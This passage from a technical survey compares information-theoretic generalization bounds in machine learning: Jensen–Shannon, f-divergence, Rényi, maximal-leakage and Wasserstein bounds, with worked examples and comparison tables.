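Dong and colleagues compare both risks with their average:

js(p,q) = ½ kl(p‖m) + ½ kl(q‖m).

This binary Jensen–Shannon divergence is zero when the two risks are equal and reaches log 2 when one is 0 and the other is 1. For a loss in [0,1], the bound is js(p,q) ≤ B, where B is again the average information in a single loss.

The bound rests on a lemma about a fair bit Y and another variable X. If X is also binary, the lemma is an equality and the proof is short. Let X equal 1 with probability p when Y = 0 and with probability q when Y = 1. Overall, X equals 1 with probability m. Mutual information is the average relative entropy between the distribution of X given Y and its overall distribution. Each value of Y has probability 1/2, so

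I(X;Y) = ½ kl(p‖m) + ½ kl(q‖m) = js(p,q).

A loss between 0 and 1 can be randomly rounded to 0 or 1 without changing its averages. The equality holds for the rounded loss, and the data-processing inequality then gives an inequality for the original loss. Finally, averaging over the n pairs cannot increase the left-hand side, because js is jointly convex in p and q.

In the one-bit example, p = 0 and q = 1/2, so m = 1/4 and

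js(0,1/2) = h(1/4) − ½ h(1/2) = 0.562 − 0.347 = 0.216 nats,

where h is the entropy of a coin. Conversely, given a training risk of 0 and 0.216 nats, the largest q that satisfies the inequality is exactly 1/2. Dong and colleagues print the loss in this example as 1 when w equals z, which would make the training risk 1. Their stated training risk of 0 requires a loss of 1 when w differs from z.

Wang and Mao have another exact formula for algorithms with zero training error under the 0-1 loss:

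q = (1/(n log 2)) Σᵢ I(Δᵢ;Uᵢ).

If the model is right on both members of a pair, Δᵢ is zero and provides no information about the bit. If it is wrong on the unused member, the sign of Δᵢ reveals the bit, providing log 2 nats of information. The information is therefore log 2 times the probability of an error on fresh data. In the one-bit example, the information is 0.347 nats, so the error probability is 0.347/0.693 = 1/2. For the same example, the weighted bound based on a single loss gives 0.62, and the binary relative entropy bound gives 0.59.

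The table compares the resulting limits on the population risk for three hypothetical learners with 0-1 loss. It assumes that errors on the two members of a pair are independent given the selection bit, that all pairs are alike, and that the information, measured without the pool, is known exactly.

| Training risk | Population risk | Square root, loss difference | Binary relative entropy, loss pair | Weighted with best constants, one loss | Binary Jensen–Shannon, one loss |
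|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.372 | 0.134 | 0.104 | 0.100 |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.185 | 0.120 | 0.102 | 0.100 |
| 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.448 | 0.441 | 0.426 | 0.400 |

The weighted bound comes close in the first two rows because its inequality contains the half of the terms in 2js(p,q) that involve the probabilities of an error. The missing terms involve the probabilities of a correct answer, 1 − p and 1 − q. They are negligible when errors are rare but matter when the risks approach 1/2.

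### What exact tightness means

Under the 0-1 loss, Dong and colleagues' bound becomes an equation for the population risk if the training risk does not exceed the population risk and the algorithm treats its examples alike. The first condition is needed because js does not depend on which risk is larger. An algorithm that sees two coin flips and outputs the first violates the second condition. Its training risk is 1/4 and its population risk is 1/2, but the average information of 0.108 nats allows a population risk of up to 0.71. Shuffling the flips before training reduces the information to 0.034 nats and restores equality. With randomly rounded losses, the equation holds for any loss in [0,1]. Dong and colleagues extend it to unbounded losses by adding up the probabilities that the rounded loss reaches 1, 2, 3 and so on, but then the training risk must not exceed the population risk at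 any of these levels.

The equation gives no new way to find the population risk q, because the information in a rounded loss is js(p,q) by the lemma, which already depends on q. Inverting js at a known p only returns the same q. In their proofs for zero training error, Wang and Mao likewise write the single-loss information as a function of q, h(q/2) − ½h(q). Estimating the information from repeated training runs requires recording how often the model errs on unused examples, and that frequency is already an estimate of q.

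The circularity is clear in the version that Dong and colleagues state with the Wasserstein distance. For a rounded loss, the distance between its distribution given Uᵢ and its overall distribution is |q − p|/2. The formula doubles the average distance, which gives a gap of |q − p|. When such a bound closely matches a network's measured error, the match therefore follows from algebra, apart from sampling error, and does not explain why the network generalizes.

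This circularity affects some measured bounds less than others. The information in a loss difference also depends on how often the errors on the two members of a pair coincide, and f-CMI depends on predictions whose losses are the same. These bounds can therefore fail to match the generalization gap, so a close match is informative about the algorithm. Measuring them still requires the unused half of the pool. With n = 1,000, those examples directly bound a trained model's population risk to within 0.039 of its error on them, at 95 per cent confidence.

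### When analysis supplies the information

The inequalities are more useful when a proof bounds the information without measuring the losses. An upper bound on one quantity in the chain also holds for the less detailed ones, so a bound on CMI from stability or added noise also bounds the information in the losses. For a 0-1 loss and an algorithm that treats its examples alike, the comparison of the risks through js is exactly tight, so any looseness comes from the estimate of the information.

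Hellström and Durisi give an example for classification with N classes. The Natarajan dimension extends the VC dimension to more than two classes. It is the size of the largest set of points for which one can choose two different labels per point such that the class realizes every way of picking one of the two at each point. For a known pool, the model's predictions determine its losses, so counting the possible labellings limits evaluated CMI. If the Natarajan dimension is d, the result is

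evaluated CMI ≤ d log(N(N − 1)en/d) nats.

With ten classes, d = 10 and n = 10,000, this is 124 nats, or 0.0124 per pair. Suppose the expected training risk is 0.01. The four comparisons then limit the population risk as follows:

| Comparison | Limit on population risk |
|---|---|
| Square root | 0.168 |
| Binary Jensen–Shannon | 0.068 |
| Binary relative entropy | 0.059 |
| Weighted, best constants | 0.046 |

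The Jensen–Shannon comparison was exact when the information was known, but it is no longer the best, because it requires the information in one loss and the counting argument limits only the information in the pair. When errors are rare and independent, one loss usually carries about half as much information as the pair, but the proof cannot use this. In the one-bit example, if we know only that a pair of losses carries 0.347 nats, the Jensen–Shannon comparison allows a population risk of 0.71, while the weighted comparison still gives 1/2.

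A counting argument also gives a high-probability bound that is only slightly looser. Hellström and Durisi replace the mutual information with the relative entropy between the distribution of the losses given the actual selection bits and the average of that distribution over all possible selections from the same pool. With the same numbers and a training risk of 0.01, their binary relative entropy bound limits the risk on the unused half of the pool to 0.062 with 95 per cent confidence, where both risks are averaged over the algorithm's randomness. Bounding the population risk requires a further, standard concentration step.

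Working with losses also makes the result specific to one loss function, as Lu and colleagues point out. If a hospital decides that missing a disease is ten times as bad as a false alarm, a limit on the information in the old 0-1 losses may not apply to the new losses, because the old ones do not distinguish the two kinds of error. A limit on f-CMI still applies, since the new losses depend on the same predictions and labels, and so does a limit on the information in the model.

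## Replacing relative entropy with other divergences

The bounds so far differ in what they compare the output with, but almost all of them measure dependence with relative entropy. This requires a condition on exponential averages of the loss. Other divergences need weaker conditions, and some give much stronger guarantees for a single training run.

An f-divergence starts from a convex function f with f(1) = 0 and averages it over the ratio of two distributions:

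D_f(P‖Q) = E_Q[f(P/Q)].

The choice f(x) = x log x gives relative entropy, and f(x) = (x − 1)² gives the chi-squared divergence. Each f has a conjugate f*(y), the largest value of xy − f(x) over x ≥ 0. By definition xy ≤ f(x) + f*(y). Setting x = P/Q and y = F, then averaging under Q, gives a change of measure for any function F:

E_P[F] ≤ D_f(P‖Q) + E_Q[f*(F)].

For relative entropy, f* is an exponential, and adding the best constant to F recovers the Donsker–Varadhan inequality. For chi-squared, f*(y) is at most y + y²/4, so the loss needs only a finite variance. With the best constant and scale for F, the inequality becomes

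|E_P[F] − E_Q[F]| ≤ √(Var_Q(F) · χ²(P‖Q)).

### Chi-squared on the two examples

In the one-bit example, the training flip and the output always agree under the joint distribution, but only half the time under the product of their marginals. The ratio of the two distributions is therefore 2 when they agree and 0 when they differ, and the chi-squared divergence is 1. The loss under independence is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so its variance is 1/4. The bound is √(1/4 × 1) = 1/2, which equals the true gap, whereas the mutual information bound was 0.589.

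The chi-squared bound is also nearly tight for the Gaussian mean. As before, only the term −2ab of the squared loss contributes to the gap, where a and b are the deviations of the output and of one training draw from the true mean. This term has standard deviation 2v/√n under independence, and the chi-squared divergence for one draw is 1/(n − 1). The bound is therefore 2v/√(n(n − 1)), or 0.0201v at n = 100, compared with a true gap of 0.02v.

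The chi-squared bound is much looser than the mutual information bound when the output depends strongly on the data, because chi-squared is at least e^I − 1, where I = I(S;W) is the mutual information. If I is 10 nats, chi-squared is at least 22,025. For a loss with variance 1/4 and n = 10,000, the chi-squared bound is then at least 0.74, while the mutual information bound is 0.022.

The chi-squared divergence can also be infinite when mutual information is small. For a deterministic algorithm with K possible outputs, the divergence equals K − 1, however rare some of the outputs are. If a deterministic algorithm picks model k with probability 2⁻ᵏ for k = 1, 2, 3, …, the mutual information is 1.39 nats but the chi-squared divergence is infinite.

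This cannot happen with a selection bit. Let Δᵢ be the loss difference for pair i, and let m be the average of (−1)^{Uᵢ} once Δᵢ is known. Since the bit is fair, χ²(Δᵢ;Uᵢ) is the average of m², which is at most 1. The pair contributes E[Δᵢm] to the gap, so

|gap| ≤ (1/n) Σᵢ √(E[Δᵢ²] · χ²(Δᵢ;Uᵢ)).

For a fair bit, chi-squared is at most twice the mutual information, so this bound is never looser than the version with 2I(Δᵢ;Uᵢ) in the previous section. In the one-bit example, both factors are 1/2, and the bound is again exact.

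Wang and Mao (2024), in *Generalization Bounds via Conditional f-Information*, treat selection bits for a general f. Most derivations choose F proportional to the loss difference and then need an upper limit on E_Q[f*(F)]. They instead choose F so that f*(F) is itself proportional to (−1)^{Uᵢ}Δᵢ, which averages to zero when the bit is independent of the losses. The term disappears, and what remains is to bound F from below. For relative entropy and loss differences in [−1,1], this gives

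|gap| ≤ (1/n) Σᵢ √(2(E[Δᵢ²] + |gᵢ|) I(Δᵢ;Uᵢ)),

where gᵢ is the gap at pair i. The version in the previous section is tighter because it has no |gᵢ|. The method also yields bounds for Jensen–Shannon divergence and for squared Hellinger distance, where f(x) = (√x − 1)². The Hellinger version performed best in Wang and Mao's experiments.

### Jensen–Shannon information and auxiliary distributions

Relative entropy becomes infinite when the joint distribution puts probability on outcomes that the product distribution rules out. Aminian, Toni and Rodrigues (2020), in *Jensen-Shannon Information Based Characterization of the Generalization Error of Learning Algorithms*, avoid this by going through a third distribution R. They bound the change in average loss from the joint distribution to R and from R to the product, then add the two. If R is the equal mixture of the two distributions, neither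 relative entropy exceeds log 2. The average of the two relative entropies is the Jensen–Shannon information I_JS, and the bound is

|gap| ≤ (2/n) Σᵢ √(2σ² I_JS(W;Zᵢ)),

where the loss must be sub-Gaussian with parameter σ under the mixture. The right-hand side never exceeds 2.35σ. For a loss in [0,1] that ceiling is 1.18, so a finite bound may still be vacuous.

I_JS(W;Zᵢ) equals the quantity I(W;Uᵢ|Z̃ᵢ⁰) introduced earlier, because the selection bit Uᵢ determines whether the example Z̃ᵢ⁰ was in training, and so whether the example and the output come from their joint distribution or from the product of their marginals. For a loss in [0,1], the two square-root bounds are therefore the same. In the one-bit example, both give 0.657.

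Jensen–Shannon information gives the better bound when it is less than a quarter of the mutual information. Aminian and colleagues prove that 3.84 nats of mutual information per example is enough to guarantee this, but less can suffice. In their example, the output is a weighted average of two Gaussian draws and the squared loss is capped. The Jensen–Shannon bound is tighter once the smaller weight drops below 0.25. At a weight of 0.25, the output carries 1.15 nats of information about the more heavily weighted draw, and both bounds are about 46% of the largest possible loss.

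Aminian, Masiha and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Algorithm Generalization Error Bounds via Auxiliary Distributions*, allow unequal mixtures, which connect the mutual information bound at one extreme to a lautum information bound at the other. They also reverse the two relative entropies, measuring R against the joint distribution and against the product. The best R then leads to a Rényi divergence. For order α, this divergence is

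D_α(P‖Q) = (1/(α − 1)) log E_Q[(P/Q)^α].

The Rényi divergence of order α, D_α, tends to relative entropy as α approaches 1 and equals log(1 + χ²) at α = 2. For α between 0 and 1 and a loss in [0,1], the expected generalization gap is at most the average over examples of √(D_α/(2α)), where D_α compares the joint distribution of W and Zᵢ with the product of their marginals.

Rényi divergences of order below 1 can give finite bounds when an algorithm sometimes reveals a continuous example exactly. Suppose an algorithm outputs its only training example with probability 0.01 and an independent draw otherwise, and the loss is 1 unless the output equals the example. The generalization gap is 0.01, but the mutual information is infinite. The Rényi bound of order 1/2 is 0.10, and the Jensen–Shannon bound is 0.083. If the algorithm always outputs its example, Rényi divergences of order below 1 are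 also infinite, because the joint distribution of example and output no longer overlaps with the product of their marginals. Accordingly, Aminian and colleagues claim finite bounds only for some deterministic algorithms.

### α-mutual information and maximal leakage

Esposito, Gastpar and Issa (2019), in *Generalization Error Bounds Via Rényi-, f-Divergences and Maximal Leakage*, use orders above 1 to bound the probability of a large difference between the two risks on a single run. Their measure is Sibson's α-mutual information,

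I_α(S,W) = min over Q_W of D_α(P_{S,W}‖P_S Q_W),

which compares the joint distribution with the best product instead of the one that uses the actual output distribution. The choice matters for the algorithm that picks model k with probability 2⁻ᵏ. Its chi-squared divergence is infinite, and so is its Rényi divergence of order 2 from the ordinary product. The best Q_W gives more probability to rare models, and I₂ is only 1.76 nats.

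As α goes to infinity, I_α becomes the maximal leakage. For finite sets of outputs and training sets,

leakage = log Σ_w max_s P(w|s).

Maximal leakage is the logarithm of the largest factor by which seeing the algorithm's output W can improve someone's chance of guessing any function of the training set S. A deterministic algorithm with K possible outputs has a maximal leakage of log K. Maximal leakage depends on the data distribution only through which training sets are possible, so an analyst can often calculate it without knowing that distribution.

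For a fixed model and a σ-sub-Gaussian loss, the two risks differ by more than η with probability at most 2 exp(−nη²/(2σ²)). To extend this to a trained model, write the probability of failure as a sum over models w and over the training sets on which w fails. Replacing P(w|s) by its largest value over s gives

P(|L(W) − L_S(W)| > η) ≤ 2 exp(leakage − nη²/(2σ²)).

For a deterministic algorithm with K outputs, this is the familiar union bound, which multiplies the failure probability for one model by K. Leakage extends it to algorithms that choose their output partly at random. For general α above 1, Hölder's inequality gives

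P(|L(W) − L_S(W)| > η) ≤ exp(((α − 1)/α)(I_α + log 2 − nη²/(2σ²))).

A smaller α reduces the information but weakens the exponent. At α = 1 the exponent vanishes, so this method gives only a trivial bound in terms of mutual information.

### Comparing two coin flips

Liu, Fan and Gündüz (2026), in *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds via a Novel Class of Change of Measure*, derive such guarantees from a single application of the data-processing inequality. Let E be the bad event that the two risks differ by more than η. It has some probability p under the joint distribution P and some probability q under the product Q. Now replace each outcome by a single bit that records whether E occurred. P becomes a coin flip with probability p, and Q becomes one with probability q. Processing cannot increase an f-divergence, so

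q f(p/q) + (1 − q) f((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ≤ D_f(P‖Q).

The fixed-model inequality shows that q is small, so the analyst solves for the largest p that this allows. Esposito and colleagues had used the same comparison but replaced the second term with a cruder lower bound.

No inequality that uses only q and D_f(P‖Q) can give a tighter bound for one event. For any Q and E, multiplying all probabilities inside E by p/q and all those outside by (1 − p)/(1 − q) gives a P whose divergence from Q equals that between the two coins. Any loss therefore comes from discarding everything except whether E occurred. Liu and colleagues reach the same conclusion by restricting F in the variational formula to functions that take one value on E and another outside it. The result covers arbitrary pairs of distributions. The leakage bound also uses the fact that the fixed-model inequality holds for every w separately.

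For mutual information, the coin comparison gives roughly

p ≤ (I(S;W) + log 2)/log(1/q).

Because log(1/q) grows only in proportion to n, making the permitted failure probability δ ten times smaller takes about ten times as many examples. With leakage, the required n grows only with log(1/δ). The table gives the number of examples that two deterministic algorithms need to keep the two risks within 0.05 of each other, for a loss in [0,1]. One algorithm picks each of 1,000 models equally often, and the other picks model k with probability 2⁻ᵏ.

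| Algorithm | Measure | Nats | n for δ = 0.01 | n for δ = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 models | Mutual information | 6.91 | 139,000 | 1.4 billion |
| 1,000 models | α-mutual information, α = 2 | 6.91 | 3,400 | 7,000 |
| 1,000 models | Maximal leakage | 6.91 | 2,400 | 4,300 |
| Model k with probability 2⁻ᵏ | Mutual information | 1.39 | 29,000 | 277 million |
| Model k with probability 2⁻ᵏ | α-mutual information, α = 2 | 1.76 | 2,300 | 6,000 |
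| Model k with probability 2⁻ᵏ | Maximal leakage | infinite | none | none |

As with CMI, the dependence on 1/δ reflects a real limitation of mutual information, which averages rare failures over all runs. If an algorithm memorizes 1,000 random bits of its training data in one run out of a hundred and outputs a fixed model otherwise, its mutual information is 6.93 nats, almost the same as for the choice among 1,000 models, but its leakage is 689 nats.

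Leakage gives too loose a bound for this algorithm because its failures are rare. The hockey-stick divergence E_γ, which adds up only the part of P that exceeds γ times Q, gives a tighter one. The coin comparison gives p ≤ γq + E_γ(P‖Q). At γ = 1, where E_γ is the total variation distance, the bound for the memorizing algorithm is p ≤ q + 0.01. Liu and colleagues also apply this bound to approximate differential privacy, a guarantee that replacing one training example changes the probability of any set of outputs by at most a fixed factor plus a small constant. Among the measures they consider, only E_γ has an explicit and useful upper bound for every algorithm with this guarantee.

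Chi-squared is an alternative when leakage is infinite. The coin comparison gives p ≤ q + √(q(1 − q)χ²), which still falls exponentially with n if χ² stays bounded, but with half the exponent. One example is an algorithm that outputs the mean of 100 Gaussian draws of variance 1, plus noise of variance 0.01, with the squared loss capped at 1. Its leakage is infinite because the sample mean could lie anywhere on the line, but χ² is 1 and the mutual information is 0.35 nats. At 95 per cent confidence, the limit on the difference between the risks is 0.18 using chi-squared and 0.24 using mutual information, compared with 0.14 for a model independent of the data. At 99.99 per cent confidence, the chi-squared limit rises to 0.31 and the mutual information limit becomes vacuous.

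### Heavy-tailed losses

When large losses are so common that their exponential averages are infinite, small mutual information no longer guarantees a small bias. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, prove this with an example in which an analyst has N independent positive estimates, each exceeding x with probability exp(−x^θ) for some θ below 1. The analyst reports the largest estimate with probability 1/log N and a random one otherwise. For θ = 1/2, raising N from a thousand to a million increases the mutual information from 0.59 to 0.74 nats, and it never exceeds 1 for any N. The same change in N raises the bias from 8 to 15, and the bias grows without limit as N increases.

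Zhang and colleagues recover a bound by using Rényi information of order above 1, which gives more weight to large probability ratios. The same problem affects language models trained to maximize a learned reward. If the reward is heavy-tailed under the original model, another model can have an arbitrarily high average reward even when its relative entropy from the original is kept below any given positive limit. For the tails in this example, limiting the Rényi divergence bounds the increase in reward.

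A more direct approach matches the measure of dependence to the moments that exist. Momeni Hamaneh, Mojahedian and Yassaee (2026), in *Generalization Bounds via Vector-Valued $L_p$ Correlation $V_{\alpha}$*, define

V_α(S;W) = E_W[(E_S|P(W|S)/P(W) − 1|^α)^{1/α}],

where W and S are drawn independently. Applying Hölder's inequality to each model gives

|gap| ≤ max_w (E|L_S(w) − L(w)|^q)^{1/q} · V_α(S;W), with 1/α + 1/q = 1.

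At α = 1, V_α is twice the total variation distance, and the loss factor is the worst deviation over all training sets. At α = 2, the loss factor is a standard deviation, and V₂ is the average over outputs of the square root of each output's chi-squared divergence. V₂ is therefore never larger than √χ² and can be finite when χ² is infinite. For the algorithm that picks model k with probability 2⁻ᵏ, V₂ is 2.1. In the one-bit example, V_α is 1 and the loss factor is 1/2 for every α, so the bound is exact.

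For α above 2, q lies between 1 and 2, and the loss may have infinite variance. The loss factor then shrinks like n^{−1/α}. With q = 1.5 and α = 3, halving this factor takes eight times as many examples, compared with four times when the variance is finite. *Generalization Bounds Under Heavy-Tailed Losses* (Aminian, 2026) assumes a bounded moment of order 1 + ε and obtains the rate n^{−ε/(1+ε)}, which is the same rate with q = 1 + ε.

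V_α can still be hard to control. For a Gibbs algorithm with inverse temperature 10, a loss in [0,1] and n = 10,000, the stability argument of Momeni Hamaneh and colleagues bounds the gap by about 340,000, whereas the exact formula for the algorithm leads to a bound of 0.0005. They also estimated versions of the bound for selection bits on networks that classify handwritten 4s and 9s. With the 0-1 loss, the version based on loss differences was about twice the measured gap. With a capped cross-entropy loss, the ratio of the bound to the measured gap grew from 7 to 28 as n increased, because the bound uses the range of the loss differences instead of their typical size. The choice of α made no difference in these experiments, since the two values of a fair bit always deviate equally from independence.

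Exponential guarantees are still possible in the direction that matters most, where the training risk is too low. If losses are non-negative, a rare huge loss can only make the training risk too high. Eshima, Esposito and Paudice (2026), in *A One-Sided McDiarmid-Type Inequality for Heavy Tails via Reverse KL Tensorization*, credit Aminian with the resulting inequality for averages. For a fixed model whose loss satisfies E[ℓᵖ] ≤ Mᵖ, with p between 1 and 2,

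P(L(w) − L_S(w) > t) ≤ exp(−((p − 1)/p) · n(t/M)^{p/(p−1)}).

The leakage argument works for any bad event, so it extends this inequality to trained models by adding the leakage to the exponent. Suppose an algorithm chooses among 1,000 models and M = 1. To ensure with 99 per cent confidence that the population risk exceeds the training risk by at most 0.1, the algorithm needs about 2,300 examples at p = 2 and 34,500 at p = 1.5. Eshima and colleagues extend the inequality from averages to more general functions of independent data, which gives one-sided guarantees for infinite classes of finite Rademacher complexity.

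PAC-Bayesian bounds also improve gradually as more moments of the loss become finite. *A note on generalization bounds for losses with finite moments* (Rodríguez-Gálvez, Rivasplata and colleagues, 2024) splits the loss at a threshold and bounds the two parts separately. The rate improves from 1/√n when only the second moment is finite towards 1/n as the loss becomes essentially bounded.

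## Bounds based on Wasserstein distance

An f-divergence depends only on the ratio of the probabilities that two distributions assign to each outcome, so it ignores how far apart the outcomes are. Suppose an algorithm outputs 1 after one training set and 1.001 after another. The relative entropy between the outputs is infinite, just as it would be for outputs of 1 and 1,000, even though a loss that changes gradually with the output is nearly the same at 1 and 1.001.

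The Wasserstein distance takes this closeness into account. A coupling of two distributions P and Q is a joint distribution of X and Y in which X has distribution P and Y has distribution Q. If ρ measures the distance between two outputs, then

Wass(P,Q) = min over couplings of E[ρ(X,Y)].

For the outputs 1 and 1.001, the Wasserstein distance is 0.001.

### From duality to a bound

A function f is K-Lipschitz if |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ K·ρ(x,y) for all x and y, which limits its slope to K. By the Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality, Wass(P,Q) is the largest value of E_P[f] − E_Q[f] over all 1-Lipschitz functions f.

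A generalization bound requires only the easier half of this theorem. For any coupling (X,Y) of P and Q, E_P[f] − E_Q[f] equals E[f(X) − f(Y)], which is at most K·E[ρ(X,Y)] when f is K-Lipschitz. Minimizing over couplings gives the upper bound K·Wass(P,Q). The harder half shows that no smaller measure of distance would work for every Lipschitz function.

Now suppose the loss ℓ(w,z) is K-Lipschitz in w for every example z. The training risk is an average of such losses, so it is K-Lipschitz too. Let W′ have the output's average distribution P_W but be independent of S. The expected training risk of W′ is then the expected population risk of W. Applying the inequality at each training set and averaging gives

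|gap| ≤ K·E[Wass(P(W|S), P_W)].

The proof uses no condition on the tails of the loss. For example, for the absolute loss |w − z| with w restricted to [0,1], the bound holds with K = 1 even if the data have heavy tails, as long as the expected loss is finite. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues show in their 2024 monograph that P_W can also be replaced with any fixed distribution Q. This doubles the constant in the bound, because the proof then has to use L(w) − L_S(w), whose slope can reach 2K.

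In 2018, Lopez and Jog bounded the gap by a Wasserstein distance between the distribution of the training set and its distribution given the output. Wang, Diaz and colleagues proved the output-side bound above in 2019. Its weakness is that it does not automatically shrink as n grows. If a deterministic algorithm picks each of 1,000 models equally often and the loss lies in [0,1], the bound is 0.999 for every n, while the mutual information bound is 0.019 at n = 10,000.

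Rodríguez-Gálvez, Bassi and colleagues (2021), in *Tighter Expected Generalization Error Bounds via Wasserstein Distance*, fixed this by applying duality to each example separately:

|gap| ≤ (K/n) Σᵢ E[Wass(P(W|Zᵢ), P_W)].

The individual-sample bound is never larger than the full bound, because P(W|Zᵢ) is the average of P(W|S) over the other examples, and averaging cannot increase a Wasserstein distance. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues also compare the output's distribution given the whole training set with its distribution given all but a random subset of the examples.

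Their supersample form compares the output's distribution given a pair and its selection bit with its distribution given the pair alone. It has a factor of 2K because the proof applies duality twice, to the training loss and to the loss on the unused example. Given only the pair, the output's distribution is an equal mixture of the two distributions that result from training on either member, so the distance from either one to the mixture is half the distance between them. This half cancels the 2, and the bound becomes K times the average distance between the two distributions. The per-example bound averages over the second member before measuring the distance, so it is never larger. For single examples, the supersample therefore doesn't improve the bound, unlike in the information bounds.

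Aminian and colleagues also apply their averaging over examples to the Wasserstein distance. Suppose an algorithm sees two fair coin flips and outputs either the first flip or the opposite of the second, with equal probability. Its generalization gap under the 0-1 loss is zero. Each flip alone shifts the output probabilities by 1/4, so the per-example bound is 0.25. The two shifts have opposite signs and cancel when averaged, so the averaged bound is zero.

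### The Gaussian mean example

The absolute loss |w − z| is 1-Lipschitz, so it suits the Gaussian mean example better than the squared loss does. With this loss, the exact generalization gap is √(2v/π)·(√(1 + 1/n) − √(1 − 1/n)), or 0.00798√v at n = 100.

As before, knowing Zᵢ shifts the output's mean by b/n, where b = Zᵢ − m, and reduces its variance from v/n to (n − 1)v/n². On the real line, the best coupling matches quantiles, so both outputs use the same standard Gaussian variable G. They then differ by b/n minus a small multiple of G, and averaging the absolute difference over b and G gives

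E[Wass(P(W|Zᵢ), P_W)] = √(2/π) · (√v/n) · √(1 + (√n − √(n − 1))²).

At n = 100 the bound is 0.00799√v, 0.12 per cent above the true gap. It is this close because the absolute loss is nearly the worst 1-Lipschitz function. Conditioning on Zᵢ shifts the output distribution towards Zᵢ, and for most outputs the loss falls in that direction at its maximum rate of 1.

| Comparison for the absolute loss, n = 100, v = 1 | Bound |
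|---|---|
| Output given the whole training set, with its average distribution | 0.113 |
| Output given one example, with its average distribution | 0.00799 |
| Output given all examples, with output given all but one | 0.0113 |
| Output given a pair and its selection bit, with output given the pair | 0.0113 |
| One example given the output, with its original distribution | 0.0799 |
| Per-example mutual information | 0.101 |

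Conditioning on the other 99 examples makes the information infinite but increases the Wasserstein bound only from 0.00799 to 0.0113. The second, third and fourth bounds decrease as 1/n, and the rest decrease as 1/√n.

The data-side bound is ten times larger than the output-side bound here, but in other problems it can be the only one that applies. In an earlier example, the algorithm outputs the direction w of a sample mean in the plane, and the loss is minus the inner product of w and z. The slope of this loss in w is the length of z, which has no upper limit, so the output-side bound does not apply. The data-side bound still does, because the slope in z is 1. Its per-example version lies between the true gap and the per-example mutual information bound. Those two agree for large n, so the data-side bound is also tight.

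### Squared loss

The slope of the squared loss (w − z)² in w is 2(w − z), which is unbounded. No single Lipschitz constant K therefore works for every output w and data point z, so the basic bound does not apply to the original Gaussian mean example.

Restricting outputs and examples to [0,1] makes the squared loss 2-Lipschitz. For the average of n fair coin flips, knowing one flip moves the output's distribution by a Wasserstein distance of 1/(2n), so the bound is 1/n, twice the true gap of 1/(2n). Capping the squared loss at 1 also makes it Lipschitz, with a slope of at most 2. For the average of 100 Gaussian draws with variance 1, the bound is then 0.016. The true gap is about 0.004, and the per-example information bound was 0.050.

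The alternative is to use smoothness, which means that the slope changes by at most a fixed amount per unit of distance. The typical slope then matters instead of the largest one. For the squared loss,

(W′ − Zᵢ)² − (W − Zᵢ)² = (W′ − W)(W′ + W − 2Zᵢ).

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the average of this product by the product of the two root mean squares. For each Zᵢ, the best coupling makes the first root mean square equal to the Wasserstein distance of order two, which averages squared distances. This distance also appears in some bounds for stochastic gradient descent. In the Gaussian mean example at n = 100, the two factors are 0.01001√v and 2.000√v, so the bound is 0.02002v, compared with a true gap of 0.02v.

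### Total variation and the return to information

Under the discrete metric, any two different outputs are at distance 1. The best coupling then makes X and Y equal as often as possible, and the Wasserstein distance becomes the total variation TV(P,Q), the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any event. Any loss in [0,1] is 1-Lipschitz under this metric, including the 0-1 loss, so

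|gap| ≤ (1/n) Σᵢ E[TV(P(W|Zᵢ), P_W)].

In the one-bit example, the output equals the training flip with probability 1 given the flip, and takes that same value with probability 1/2 without conditioning on it, so the total variation is 1/2, which is the true gap. The bound is also exact, at 0.01, for the algorithm that reveals its single continuous example with probability 0.01. For that algorithm, the Jensen–Shannon bound was 0.083 and the mutual information was infinite.

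Pinsker's inequality, TV(P,Q) ≤ √(D(P‖Q)/2), converts total variation bounds into mutual information bounds. Applying it to each example and then moving the average inside the square root gives the per-example information bound for a loss in [0,1]. In the one-bit example, Pinsker's inequality raises the bound from 0.5 to 0.589. The same steps lead from the supersample form to the CMI bound. *A Hierarchical Sampling Framework for bounding the Generalization Error of Federated Learning* (2026) gives this connection as a reason for interest in the Wasserstein approach. These steps can raise the CMI bound to 1.18, even for a loss that never exceeds 1. Before Pinsker's inequality is applied, the bound is at most 1, because the total variation between a distribution and an equal mixture of it and another distribution is at most 1/2.

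Pinsker's inequality becomes useless once the relative entropy reaches 2 nats, because total variation never exceeds 1. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality,

TV(P,Q) ≤ √(1 − e^{−D(P‖Q)}),

stays below 1 for any finite relative entropy and is the tighter of the two above about 1.6 nats. At 3 nats, it gives 0.97 and Pinsker's gives 1.22. It also stops one influential example from spoiling the average. Suppose an algorithm outputs the first of its 100 continuous training examples, and the loss is 1 unless the output equals the example. I(W;Z₁) is infinite, so the mutual information bound is infinite. With the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, the first example contributes 1 and the others 0, which gives the exact gap of 0.01. If every example has infinite information, however, the bound is 1 and therefore vacuous.

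For other metrics, the Wasserstein distance is at most the total variation times the diameter B of the output space, so the same steps give |gap| ≤ KB√(I(S;W)/(2n)). Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues prove that for some Lipschitz loss and algorithm, the gap is at least KB/(2√(2n)) while this bound is 0.589KB/√n, about 1.7 times as large, so the bound cannot be improved in general by more than that factor.

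On an unbounded space, the Bobkov–Götze theorem can replace Pinsker's inequality. If every 1-Lipschitz function of the output is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ under P_W, then Wass(Q,P_W) ≤ σ√(2D(Q‖P_W)). Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues assume this only for the loss, which is less than the theorem requires. The Gaussian mean satisfies the full condition with σ = √(v/n), which gives a bound of 0.0100√v for the absolute loss. The ordinary information bound is ten times larger because its σ measures how the loss varies with both the example and the output.

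### The costs

The Lipschitz condition excludes the 0-1 loss under ordinary distances, because even a tiny move of a threshold past a data point can change the loss from 0 to 1. The discrete metric permits this loss but treats all distinct hypotheses as equally far apart. For the mean of n = 100 Gaussian draws and a general loss in [0,1], the resulting total variation bound is about 0.032, and it shrinks only like 1/√n.

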